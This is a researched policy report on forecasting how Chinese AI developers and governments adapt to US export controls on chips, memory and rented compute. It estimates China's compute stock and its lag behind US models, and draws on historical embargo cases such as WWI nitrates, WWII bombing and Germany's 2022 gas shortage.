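# Forecasting how AI developers and states adapt to restrictions on compute and AI models

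## Restrictions on chips and models, and how their targets respond

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and later extended its controls to memory, chip factories and the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Chinese developers have kept training models, using chips that Nvidia designed to fit under the limits, servers rented in Southeast Asia, smuggled hardware and chips from domestic producers. Adaptation here means anything that a restricted party, its suppliers or its government does to reduce the effect of a restriction. Forecasting what a restriction will achieve largely means predicting adaptation before most of it has happened.

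### Compute, chips and memory

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. In training, a computer feeds a model huge amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

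Nvidia's H100, the usual benchmark for AI chips, performs roughly 10¹⁵ such operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, the run would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A developer with half as many chips has to train for twice as long or do a smaller run, unless it finds a method that needs fewer operations.

A chip running a trained model has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token of output, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor, shortens the wait. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its HBM, so it can read through a model of 70 billion bytes at most 48 times a second, however fast its processor is. (When the chip serves many users at once, they share each read.) Three companies, SK Hynix,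 Samsung and Micron, have supplied nearly all of the world's HBM. A country that learns to make good processors still needs memory to match, so a state trying to limit that country's computing power can also restrict HBM.

### What a government can restrict

Hardware controls are the most developed kind of restriction. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, writes them. It usually requires a licence rather than banning exports outright, and sets a policy for judging applications. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for applications to send controlled chips to China. It set a presumption of approval for most of the other countries it covered, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The agency can thus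 open or close a market by changing its licensing policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

The hardware rules also cover the machines that make chips, because a country without access to finished chips will try to make its own. The rules apply outside the United States too, so a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence if US technology or equipment was used to make it.

Restrictions on shipping chips do little to limit rented compute, since a Chinese company that rents time on a server in Malaysia imports nothing. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how US rules kept advanced chips from Chinese companies wherever those companies were, while the companies used the same chips remotely in other people's data centres. The United States did not act against this until November 2026.

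Finished models are a third target. A state can forbid the export of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or stop foreigners from using the model over the internet. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can make more at almost no cost, so restricting them works quite differently from restricting scarce machines. It is largely too late to control an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can download its weights.

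Governments can also regulate training itself. A compute threshold imposes a legal duty or limit on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an American example from January 2025, a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cap would go further and forbid anyone from carrying out training runs above a set size.

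### The US controls since 2022

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and tools for making advanced chips.
- October 2023: the agency tightens the limits to catch chips that fell just below them, with effect from 17 November.
- 2 December 2024: controls on HBM take effect, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* records.
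- 15 January 2025: the agency issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and model weights.
- 16 January 2025: the agency publishes extra checks for the factories that make and package chips for other companies, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- April 2025: the US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the 2023 limits.
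- 13 May 2025: the agency announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most of the rule's duties were to begin, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20.
- 13 January 2026: applications for the H200 and similar chips move to case-by-case review, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
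- 31 May 2026: the agency confirms that the 2023 licence requirement still covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, a point that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces to confusion over the abandoned global rule.
- June 2026: the US government issues a directive that concerns AI models themselves rather than the chips behind them.
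- 16 November 2026: the agency releases a rule on rented compute, exports to five more countries and foreign chip factories, and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out.

Several of these entries respond to earlier adaptation. The 2023 rule addressed chips designed to get around the 2022 rule, and the November 2026 rule addressed renting compute. Other entries loosened controls, and a forecaster who assumed in early 2025 that controls would keep tightening would not have predicted the easing of controls on the H200.

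The AI Diffusion Rule also shows that a restriction can be announced without being enforced. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes an eighteen-month gap between the decision not to enforce the rule and its formal replacement. During that gap, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, and their tenants included Chinese companies.

### Who adapts

Developers have the most direct reason to adapt to restrictions. Days after the release of the November 2026 rule, Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* relayed a report that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had cancelled a $150 million lease on Nvidia B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre and suspended talks on other deals. Moonshot presumably still needs compute and has a use for the money, so although the cancellation alone suggests that the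 restriction worked, the forecast depends on where the company goes next.

The target state can also respond, by paying for chip factories or pressing its companies to buy from them. Suppliers respond according to their own interests. Nvidia redesigned its products to keep a market, while Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reportedly halted some shipments to Chinese customers in November 2026 to wait for licences. Suppliers can also cut off more trade than a restriction requires. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that companies would find it too complex to follow, "over-comply" and stop legitimate trade. The agency disputed that the rule was so hard to understand, but simplified parts of it anyway. A forecast that assumes unchanged behaviour misses over-compliance as well as adaptation, though over-compliance deepens the loss from a restriction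 rather than reducing it.

Third countries matter because restricted chips can be hosted in their data centres or shipped on through their ports. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* describes a growing trade in which operators in Southeast Asia rent computing capacity to Chinese customers. Smugglers use some of the same countries. Reuters reported that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China.

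The restricting state also changes its behaviour, under pressure from its own exporters and legislators. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved licences for about 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies. Korea JoongAng Daily adds that nobody outside the process knows how many of them arrived, so the figure is the most that Chinese companies could have received under these licences in those months.

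### Static forecasts and the offset share

A static forecast assumes that only the restricting party changes its behavior. Suppose a rule removes 100 units of compute that a country's developers would otherwise have bought. The static forecast is a loss of 100 units. If the developers then rent 25 units abroad and get 15 from domestic chips, they recover 40 units and the net loss is 60. The offset share, the fraction of the loss recovered through adaptation, is 40 percent.

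Writing L for the initial loss and s for the offset share,

net loss = L × (1 − s).

A static forecast, which ignores adaptation, overstates the loss by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the loss that adaptation offsets. If s is 40 percent, the factor is about 1.7, which many forecasters could accept. It rises to 5 at 80 percent and 10 at 90 percent. Precision about s also matters more when s is high, because a rise from 80 to 90 percent halves the net loss, while a rise from 10 to 20 percent cuts it by a ninth. Two analysts who agree that adaptation will be "substantial" may therefore still disagree by a factor of two about the effect of the rule.

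An offset share means little without a date. A company can rent servers within months, but a new chip factory takes years, so the same restriction may have a low offset share in its first year and a high one in its fifth. The share can exceed 100 percent if the restriction prompts investment that leaves the target with more compute than it would have had otherwise. L is an estimate, because nobody can observe what developers would have bought without the restriction.

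### The Lucas critique

The general case against static forecasts comes from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the standard way of advising governments on policy. Economists at the time described the economy with an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for government policy and other outside forces, e for random shocks, and θ for a set of parameters estimated from past data. To compare policies, they put a different x into the equation and kept θ as it was. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of people and firms, and that these decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. If λ describes the policy in force, the parameters are really θ(λ). A change of policy then acts twice, once through x and again through the behaviour that θ was supposed to hold fixed.

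*Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics* (Sargent, 1980) illustrates the problem with a simple example from American football. A team has four attempts, or downs, to move the ball far enough to keep it. On fourth down, a team deep in its own territory usually kicks the ball away. Anyone who had watched Houston do this every week could safely predict that it would do so again. If the league then allowed six downs, that record, though accurate until then, would be worthless for predicting what Houston would do on fourth down.

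How large can the error be? Lucas worked through a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. An existing study had estimated the effect on the assumption that firms take any credit to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to vanish will hurry to invest while it lasts. Let q be the chance that a credit appears next year when there is none now, p the chance that an existing credit survives into next year, r the cost of capital and δ the rate at which equipment wears out. The jump in desired capital when the credit comes on is then proportional to

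1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ).

With r at 0.14 and δ at 0.15, the ratio is 0.29 for a credit that firms almost never expect but believe will be permanent once it arrives (q near 0, p near 1). It is 1.99, about seven times as much, for a credit that comes often and never lasts (q near 1, p near 0). Lucas got a ratio of about 4.5 for a pattern he thought more realistic, five years off and one year on. He conceded that the ratio would be somewhat lower if firms adjusted more slowly, and these are results from a simple model, not measurements. Still, they show that the effect of the same credit at the same rate can differ several-fold depending only on how long firms think it will last.

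The same reasoning applies to chip licences. A Chinese company that can buy H200s today but expects the permission to lapse has a reason to order more than it needs this year. A forecaster who treated this year's orders as normal demand would overstate both future imports and the harm from ending the permission. When exporters complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

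Statistical proxies fail in the same way. When Chinese companies could import chips freely, the number of advanced chips in China was a fair guide to how much compute Chinese developers had. The controls gave those developers a reason to put their chips in other countries. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A count of the chips inside China would miss that share. The estimate predates the November rule, which may well have made it outdated.

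Lucas thought that people's responses to a stable, well-understood rule could be forecast. When policy is a series of separate decisions with no announced pattern, people learn it only gradually, and he expected their reactions to be unsystematic and impossible to predict statistically. US chip policy since 2022 looks much more like the second case. Past data on Chinese purchases will not be enough to predict how buyers respond to the next rule, so a forecaster has to work from buyers' options, what each option costs, and what buyers believe Washington will do.

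Not every statistical relation shifts when policy does. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* found that after the US Federal Reserve changed course to fight inflation in October 1979, the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates moved substantially, but the relation between inflation and unemployment showed little direct effect, at least until 1982. Bond traders can reprice in an afternoon, while wages take longer to adjust. If chip markets are at all similar, orders and rental contracts should respond to a new rule, or even a rumour of one, well before factory output does. A trend in domestic production may therefore stay usable for forecasting for some time after a trend in imports has broken.

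## Choosing what to forecast and against what baseline

In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that the best Chinese AI models trailed their US rivals by only 3 percent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported this as a record low that raised questions about the usefulness of export controls. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models might drop as much as nine months behind as the controls tightened. The figures differ partly because of new American releases, but also because the first is a gap in test scores and the second a gap in time. They could therefore be used to support opposite forecasts about whether the controls would work.

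### From licences to capability

A chip rule directly affects licences, but it affects what Chinese models can do only through several further steps. A forecaster can predict the outcome at any step.

| Outcome | Adaptation it reflects | Adaptation it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | Lobbying by exporters, loosening by the restricting state | Anything buyers do without a licence |
| Chips shipped | Redesigned chips, stockpiling | Smuggling, domestic production, renting |
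| Compute owned | All of the above, plus smuggling and domestic production | Renting |
| Compute usable | Renting, better software for weaker chips | Training methods that need fewer operations |
| Model capability | Every channel, including efficiency and distillation | None, but it mixes adaptation with other causes |
| Lag behind the frontier | The same | None, but it also depends on US developers |

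Licences are easy to count because one agency issues them, but the count can include chips that were never delivered, and it misses smuggled chips. Owned compute covers much more and leaves out only rented compute, but that omission is large. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI compute.

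Some commentators look beyond chips to electricity or engineers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian objects that although China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

Capability is the first outcome in the chain to reflect gains in efficiency. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with half the operations, its effective supply of compute doubles while its stock of chips stays the same. But capability also rises with talent and investment that would have come anyway, so an improvement in Chinese models is not all a response to restrictions. The lag behind US models also depends on what US developers release. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The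 Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because several US companies had released better models.

Total compute, both owned and rented, is usually the best compromise as a quantity to forecast when studying adaptation. It captures most of the ways developers and states respond to restrictions, and fewer unrelated causes affect it.

### Counting a mixed fleet

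China's chips differ so much in computing power that a plain count is a poor measure of its compute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Alibaba's chip unit had sold about 470,000 chips, which equal only 70,500 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H800 matches the H100 in computing power, so each of the 116,423 H800s that Chinese customers bought counts as one H100-equivalent.

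Peak operations per second are a reasonable guide to a chip's usefulness for training, but they don't account for the fast memory that helps in running models. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Those chips equal about 224,000 H100s in computing power but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth, because each H20 reads about 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, more than an H100 does.

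The H20 is an extreme case, but the choice of unit also matters for a whole year's supply. Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, projected that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 measured by computing power, or about 670,000 measured by memory bandwidth. If controls had stopped China from buying a million B300s that year, and all the projected chips were substitutes for those B300s, the offset share would be 32 percent by computing power and 67 percent by memory bandwidth.

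Growth rates also depend on the unit. *AI chips*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts growth over a year at 2.6-fold for computing capacity and 4.6-fold for capacity to run AI agents.

Even a figure for computing power is incomplete unless it specifies the numerical precision, because a chip does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. A reader of the ChinaTalk article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones.

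### How much compute China has

Any forecast of gains or losses needs a starting stock. ChinaTalk published two estimates in 2026, by writers who compared results only after finishing. Aqib Zakaria worked from the supply side and added up four sources, here in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
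| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access through the cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The second article quotes his total as 2.7 million. Zakaria used sales data and company reports to estimate legal purchases and domestic chips. He estimated rented compute and most of the smuggling with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random many times to produce a range of results. The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That is right only if all four estimates err in the same direction, because independent errors would partly cancel and leave a narrower range.

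Rented compute is the largest item and the least certain. Including it raises China's share of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers from 9 percent to about 14 percent. The lower figure is close to the roughly 10 percent of AI compute that Epoch AI calculates has ended up in China since 2022, including chips China makes itself.

Some of this stock may not be usable. Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and Huawei's chips may fall short of their specifications. Chinese rules against sending users' data out of the country are probably a bigger obstacle to training large models on servers rented abroad than the delay in communicating with them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can do such training because of the delay, but this seems a weak reason since, as a reader objected, the heavy traffic in a training run is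 between chips in the same data centre.

Nick Corvino's estimate, which ChinaTalk published the next day, started from demand. He listed what Chinese AI systems do, from chatbots to video surveillance, and calculated that serving it all would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He assumed that 55 percent of the chips deployed for this work are busy at any moment, which implies 431,000 chips. For training, he started from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised them by half for likely under-reporting, and extended the result to other developers, arriving at 298 million chip-hours a year. A training chip that works four months a year at 80 percent utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 chips. Together the two pools come to roughly 558,000. Finally, Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are operating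 at a given time, and divided:

558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The last step divides by 20 percent, which multiplies the estimate by five. The 20 percent comes from conversations and from the range that others commonly propose. Using 10 percent gives 5.6 million, and using 30 percent gives 1.9 million. Almost any total Zakaria was likely to reach would fall between those two figures, so the match at 2.8 million adds little confidence in either estimate.

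The two utilisation figures also seem to overlap, because the 558,000 chips already include idle ones. Training occupies about 34,000 chips on average over the year, and adding the 237,000 gives 271,000 in use at a typical moment. If those are 20 percent of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million chips, half of Corvino's figure. Corvino acknowledged that both writers might be wrong in ways that cancel out, and Zakaria was confident in his own total only to within a factor of ten.

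Any estimate of the stock soon goes out of date. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A forecast for the end of 2027 therefore needs a projected baseline for that date, as well as an estimate of the stock in 2026.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI measures lags with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date on which the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026. US models had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5,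 so K2.6 was about five months behind at release.

Averaged over the days from 2023 to December 2025, the Chinese lag was seven months, and it ranged from four to 14. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch AI's newer figures for open-weight models are a fair substitute for an update. Its data for 1 January to 28 May 2026 can defensibly be summarized as an average lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the method. Epoch AI found four months using a more lenient test, which counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the benchmark results. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher gives six months. Dividing the average gap of 8 ECI points by Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier rises 14 points a year gives about seven months.

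scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes three ways to date a gap: from the next US model above the Chinese one, from the next one below, or from fitted trend lines. Dating from the model above tends to give a short lag, because US developers may have reached the Chinese level some time before that release. Dating from a model below does the reverse. Measured from GPT-5, which scored slightly lower, K2.6 was over eight months behind. Trend lines avoid both problems but assume steady progress.

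The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows daily until a better Chinese model appears. *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a secondhand HeadTopics summary of the engineer Sebastian Raschka's tracker, reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December 2026 it was still the best open model, and the lag by the same comparison had grown to 93 days. The average lag over a year is a steadier forecasting target than the lag on one date.

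Some estimates of the gap between open and closed models cover only cybersecurity. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found recent open models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places the top open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Tom's Hardware seems to have mistaken that figure for a gap in general capability.

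Benchmarks also change. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of the weight fell on private tests or hidden answers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) that the gap between the best open model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12, though the models were the same. Epoch AI had already warned that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its own estimates of their lag may be too short. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that keeping one set of tests forever wouldn't solve the problem, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Forecasters can at least specify which version of a benchmark they are using.

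Percentage gaps in scores are the least informative. The 3 percent gap from Bloomberg Intelligence is the difference between the Chinese model's 81.1 and the American model's 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. If 100 is a perfect score, the Chinese model lost 14 percent more points than the American one. The same analyst had put the gap at about 9 percent in May. A month before that, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent, or near parity, from Stanford's AI Index.

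### Three kinds of question

"How long will the Chinese lag be at the end of 2027?" requires a forecaster to weigh every rule that Washington might adopt or drop by then. "How long will it be if the United States bans a certain chip?" requires a conditional forecast, which assumes the ban and leaves its likelihood aside. "How much longer will the lag be because of the ban?" requires an estimate of the difference between two futures, only one of which anyone will observe.

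It is tempting to answer the third question by subtracting one conditional forecast from another. This can get even the direction wrong. Suppose that Chinese progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a ban, the lag would be three months if progress is fast and nine if it is slow, and a ban adds two months in either case. Washington is more likely to act when it is worried, so the chance of a ban is 80 percent if progress is fast and 20 percent if it is slow. Then

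expected lag with a ban = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 11 = 6.2 months

expected lag without a ban = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8 months.

Subtraction suggests that the ban shortens the lag by 1.6 months, when by construction it lengthens it by two. The conditional forecasts are both correct, but a ban is also evidence that Chinese progress was fast. Comparing only cases with the same rate of progress before the decision recovers the two months. (The answer to the first question, with bans and no bans equally likely overall, is 7.0 months.)

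The third question also needs a stated counterfactual. For the November 2026 rule on rented compute, the counterfactual is a world where the older chip controls remain and Chinese companies continue to rent more servers each year. Comparison with a world without any controls would show a much larger difference, most of it caused by earlier rules.

### A complete question

A question about the November rule could read:

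> How many H100-equivalents, converted by peak 8-bit operations per second, will China add to its stock of AI chips during 2027, according to the edition of Epoch AI's AI chip imports database current on 30 June 2028? How many would it have added if the United States had never issued the rule of 16 November 2026 but its other chip policies had been the same?

The database draws on customs and production data, so it covers chips made in China but not servers rented abroad, and it may miss smuggled chips. The rule could well raise the first number above the second, if companies that lose their leases in Southeast Asia buy Huawei chips instead, and that excess would be part of the adaptation to the rule. Anyone can check the first number in 2028, but the second will always be an estimate. A question about total compute, including rented servers, would be closer to what matters, but it has no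 comparable public source. When ChinaTalk asked the four major US cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, none would answer.

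## Past embargoes, blockades and arms limits as comparison cases

Older restrictions have ended, so a forecaster can compare what people expected with what happened. As with current AI restrictions, nobody can observe what would have happened without them, but historians often know how large the response was and how long it took. Both vary greatly, even between two industries in the same country during the same war.

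### Nitrates in the First World War

Germany entered the First World War dependent on Chile for nitrates, which it needed for fertiliser and explosives. It had imported roughly 750,000 tonnes in 1913, and the British blockade stopped nearly all of this trade. The army had planned for a short war, and by the autumn of 1914 officials feared that the explosives factories would run out of nitrate the following spring.

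The chemical company BASF was already making ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure. It had opened the first plant to do this at Oppau in September 1913. Explosives need nitric acid, so Carl Bosch of BASF undertook to build a plant that would convert ammonia into it, and by May 1915 the plant was working on a large scale. In the meantime, captured stocks and ammonia from coke ovens helped to make up the shortfall. A much larger ammonia works, at Leuna in central Germany, took about eleven months to build and started up in April 1917.

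Germany kept making explosives until the armistice, but farmers had perhaps half as much nitrogen as before the war, and harvests fell. The offset share was high for munitions and much lower for the economy as a whole because the government gave the army priority when nitrogen was short. The date of the blockade also mattered, because Fritz Haber had demonstrated the process in his laboratory only in 1909. Had the blockade begun in 1904, Germany would have had no process to scale up. For a forecast covering two or three years, substitutes that already work in a pilot plant deserve far more weight than ideas that still need research.

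### Ball bearings and synthetic fuel

In 1943 Allied planners looked for industries whose loss would quickly cripple the whole German war economy. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* traces their choice to a committee of analysts. The plan for the bombing offensive, *CBO Trident*, covered 76 targets in six groups of industries, including ball bearings. Tanks, aircraft and engines all need bearings, and plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's. The planners expected the loss of these plants to cut weapons production almost at once.

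The first raid, in August 1943, did severe damage. Schweinfurt's output in September was 35 percent of its earlier level, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945), which drew on captured records and interrogations. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and stayed away for four months. The Germans used the time to repair the plants and disperse production. Machine tools had survived much better than the buildings. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and factories drew on substantial stocks. Germany also bought bearings from Sweden, where the Allies were buying them too, partly to keep them from Germany. By the autumn of 1944 output had recovered, and the Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

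It is hard to say how much of that recovery came from adaptation and how much from the pause in the bombing. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later claimed that repeated attacks on all the bearing plants would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. Nobody can test the claim for bearings, but from May 1944 the Allies did attack synthetic fuel plants in this way.

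Germany made most of its aviation fuel in a few large plants, chiefly from coal. Speer's ministry assigned as many as 350,000 men to repairing, rebuilding and dispersing them, and they worked quickly. But the bombers kept returning, and Leuna, by then the largest of the fuel plants, had less and less time to recover:

| Attack on Leuna | Days until the next attack | Highest output reached in between (percent of capacity) |
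|---|---|---|
| 28 May 1944 | 40 | 75 |
| 7 July | 13 | 53 |
| 20 July | 8 | 35 |

Repairs were no slower in July than in June. Over the rest of the war, 22 attacks held Leuna to an average of 9 percent of capacity. Germany's output of synthetic aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The plants were too large and complex to split into smaller sites, and the war ended before Germany could finish its underground replacements. For both bearings and fuel, a forecast had to estimate how fast the target could restore supply and how fast its opponent would cut it again. A government that issues one chip rule and leaves it unchanged for two years gives the target time to restore supply, as the pause after Schweinfurt gave Germany.

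Germany also had a lot of slack in 1943. Much of its industry worked a single shift, and inventories were high. The air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, against 15,596 in 1942, despite heavy attacks on the aircraft plants. Slack of this kind runs out, as it did with nitrogen. The fuel plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, and monthly output of it fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000. As in the previous war, the government protected munitions by cutting farmers' share, from 54 percent to a planned 25 percent and then to nothing. Once there was no more to take from farmers, factories began to pad out explosives with rock salt.

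### Olson on essential goods

The economist Mancur Olson thought the bombing planners had made a basic mistake by reasoning as if each weapon required a fixed quantity of each input, so that a loss of bearings would cut tank production in proportion. In a VoxEU column, the economic historian Mark Harrison explains that such models predicted a crippling blow only because they assumed that substitution was impossible.

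Olson generalised the point in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), which examines how Britain survived the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars despite depending on imported food. He argued that no good is essential in itself, even if some of its uses are. When wheat runs short, people first give up the uses they value least, then shift land and labour from other activities to produce more wheat or substitutes for it. British farmers ploughed up pasture because an acre of grain feeds more people than an acre of grazing. Losing an import therefore costs a country what these adjustments cost, which may be far less than it would pay to avoid losing all its food. Olson gave much of the credit to British administrators. Germany grew more of its own food than Britain did, but its people went hungrier in the First World War.

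But the replacement resources have to come from somewhere. Harrison and Voth, who compare Britain and Germany under economic warfare, find that both governments pushed the burden onto civilians. German civilians eventually would give up no more, and war production began to fall, but getting to that point took the Allies far more time and effort than they had anticipated. Olson's argument is persuasive for the first 20 or 30 percent of a loss, but much weaker when the loss keeps growing and the easy substitutions are used up.

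### The elasticity of substitution and the German gas debate

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily users can replace one input with others. If gas becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to other inputs, users cut the ratio of gas to those inputs by σ percent. If σ is zero, no substitution is possible. If σ is 0.05, a doubling of the relative price reduces the ratio by only 3.4 percent.

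In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, German politicians were debating whether the country could manage without Russian gas, which then made up 55 percent of its gas supply. The chief executive of BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated that output would fall by no more than 3 percent in the first year. The Bundesbank estimated a loss of 5.1 percent, and estimates in studies funded by trade unions and business associations ranged from 6 to nearly 13 percent.

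Much of the disagreement was about σ. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, show why with a simple production function. If α is the share of gas in total costs, g the fraction of the gas supply that remains, and the supply of all other inputs is unchanged, output as a fraction of its old level is

[α g^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Take α as 1 percent, σ as 0.05 and a cut of 20 percent, so that g is 0.8. The inner exponent is −19, and 0.8 to the power −19 is about 69. The bracket comes to 0.69 + 0.99 = 1.68. Raising that to the power −1/19 gives 0.973, a loss of 2.7 percent. The same formula gives the rest of this table:

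| σ | Output lost with 20% less gas | Output lost with 40% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

For a cut of 20 percent, the loss is seven times larger with no substitution than with very little, a result Moll and colleagues stress. But the right-hand column shows that doubling the cut at σ = 0.05 multiplies the loss by nine. A small elasticity of substitution therefore protects an economy from a moderate shortage of a cheap input, but not from a severe one.

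Germany's gas shortage was moderate because the country found other suppliers. Russia reduced deliveries from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. From July to the following March, the lost Russian gas amounted to 41 percent of normal consumption. Extra imports from countries such as Norway and the United States replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points, or about 80 percent of the loss. Some gas also went into storage, and consumption was 20 percent lower than normal. Industry used 26 percent less gas and households 17 percent less.

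Output in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20 percent, but the rest of manufacturing declined only slightly. Total output shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. BASF moved ammonia production to its plants abroad and imported the ammonia instead of the gas needed to make it. Its managers may have been right that individual processes could not run on less gas, but they also had an interest in keeping cheap Russian supplies, and their testimony was a poor guide to how the economy would respond.

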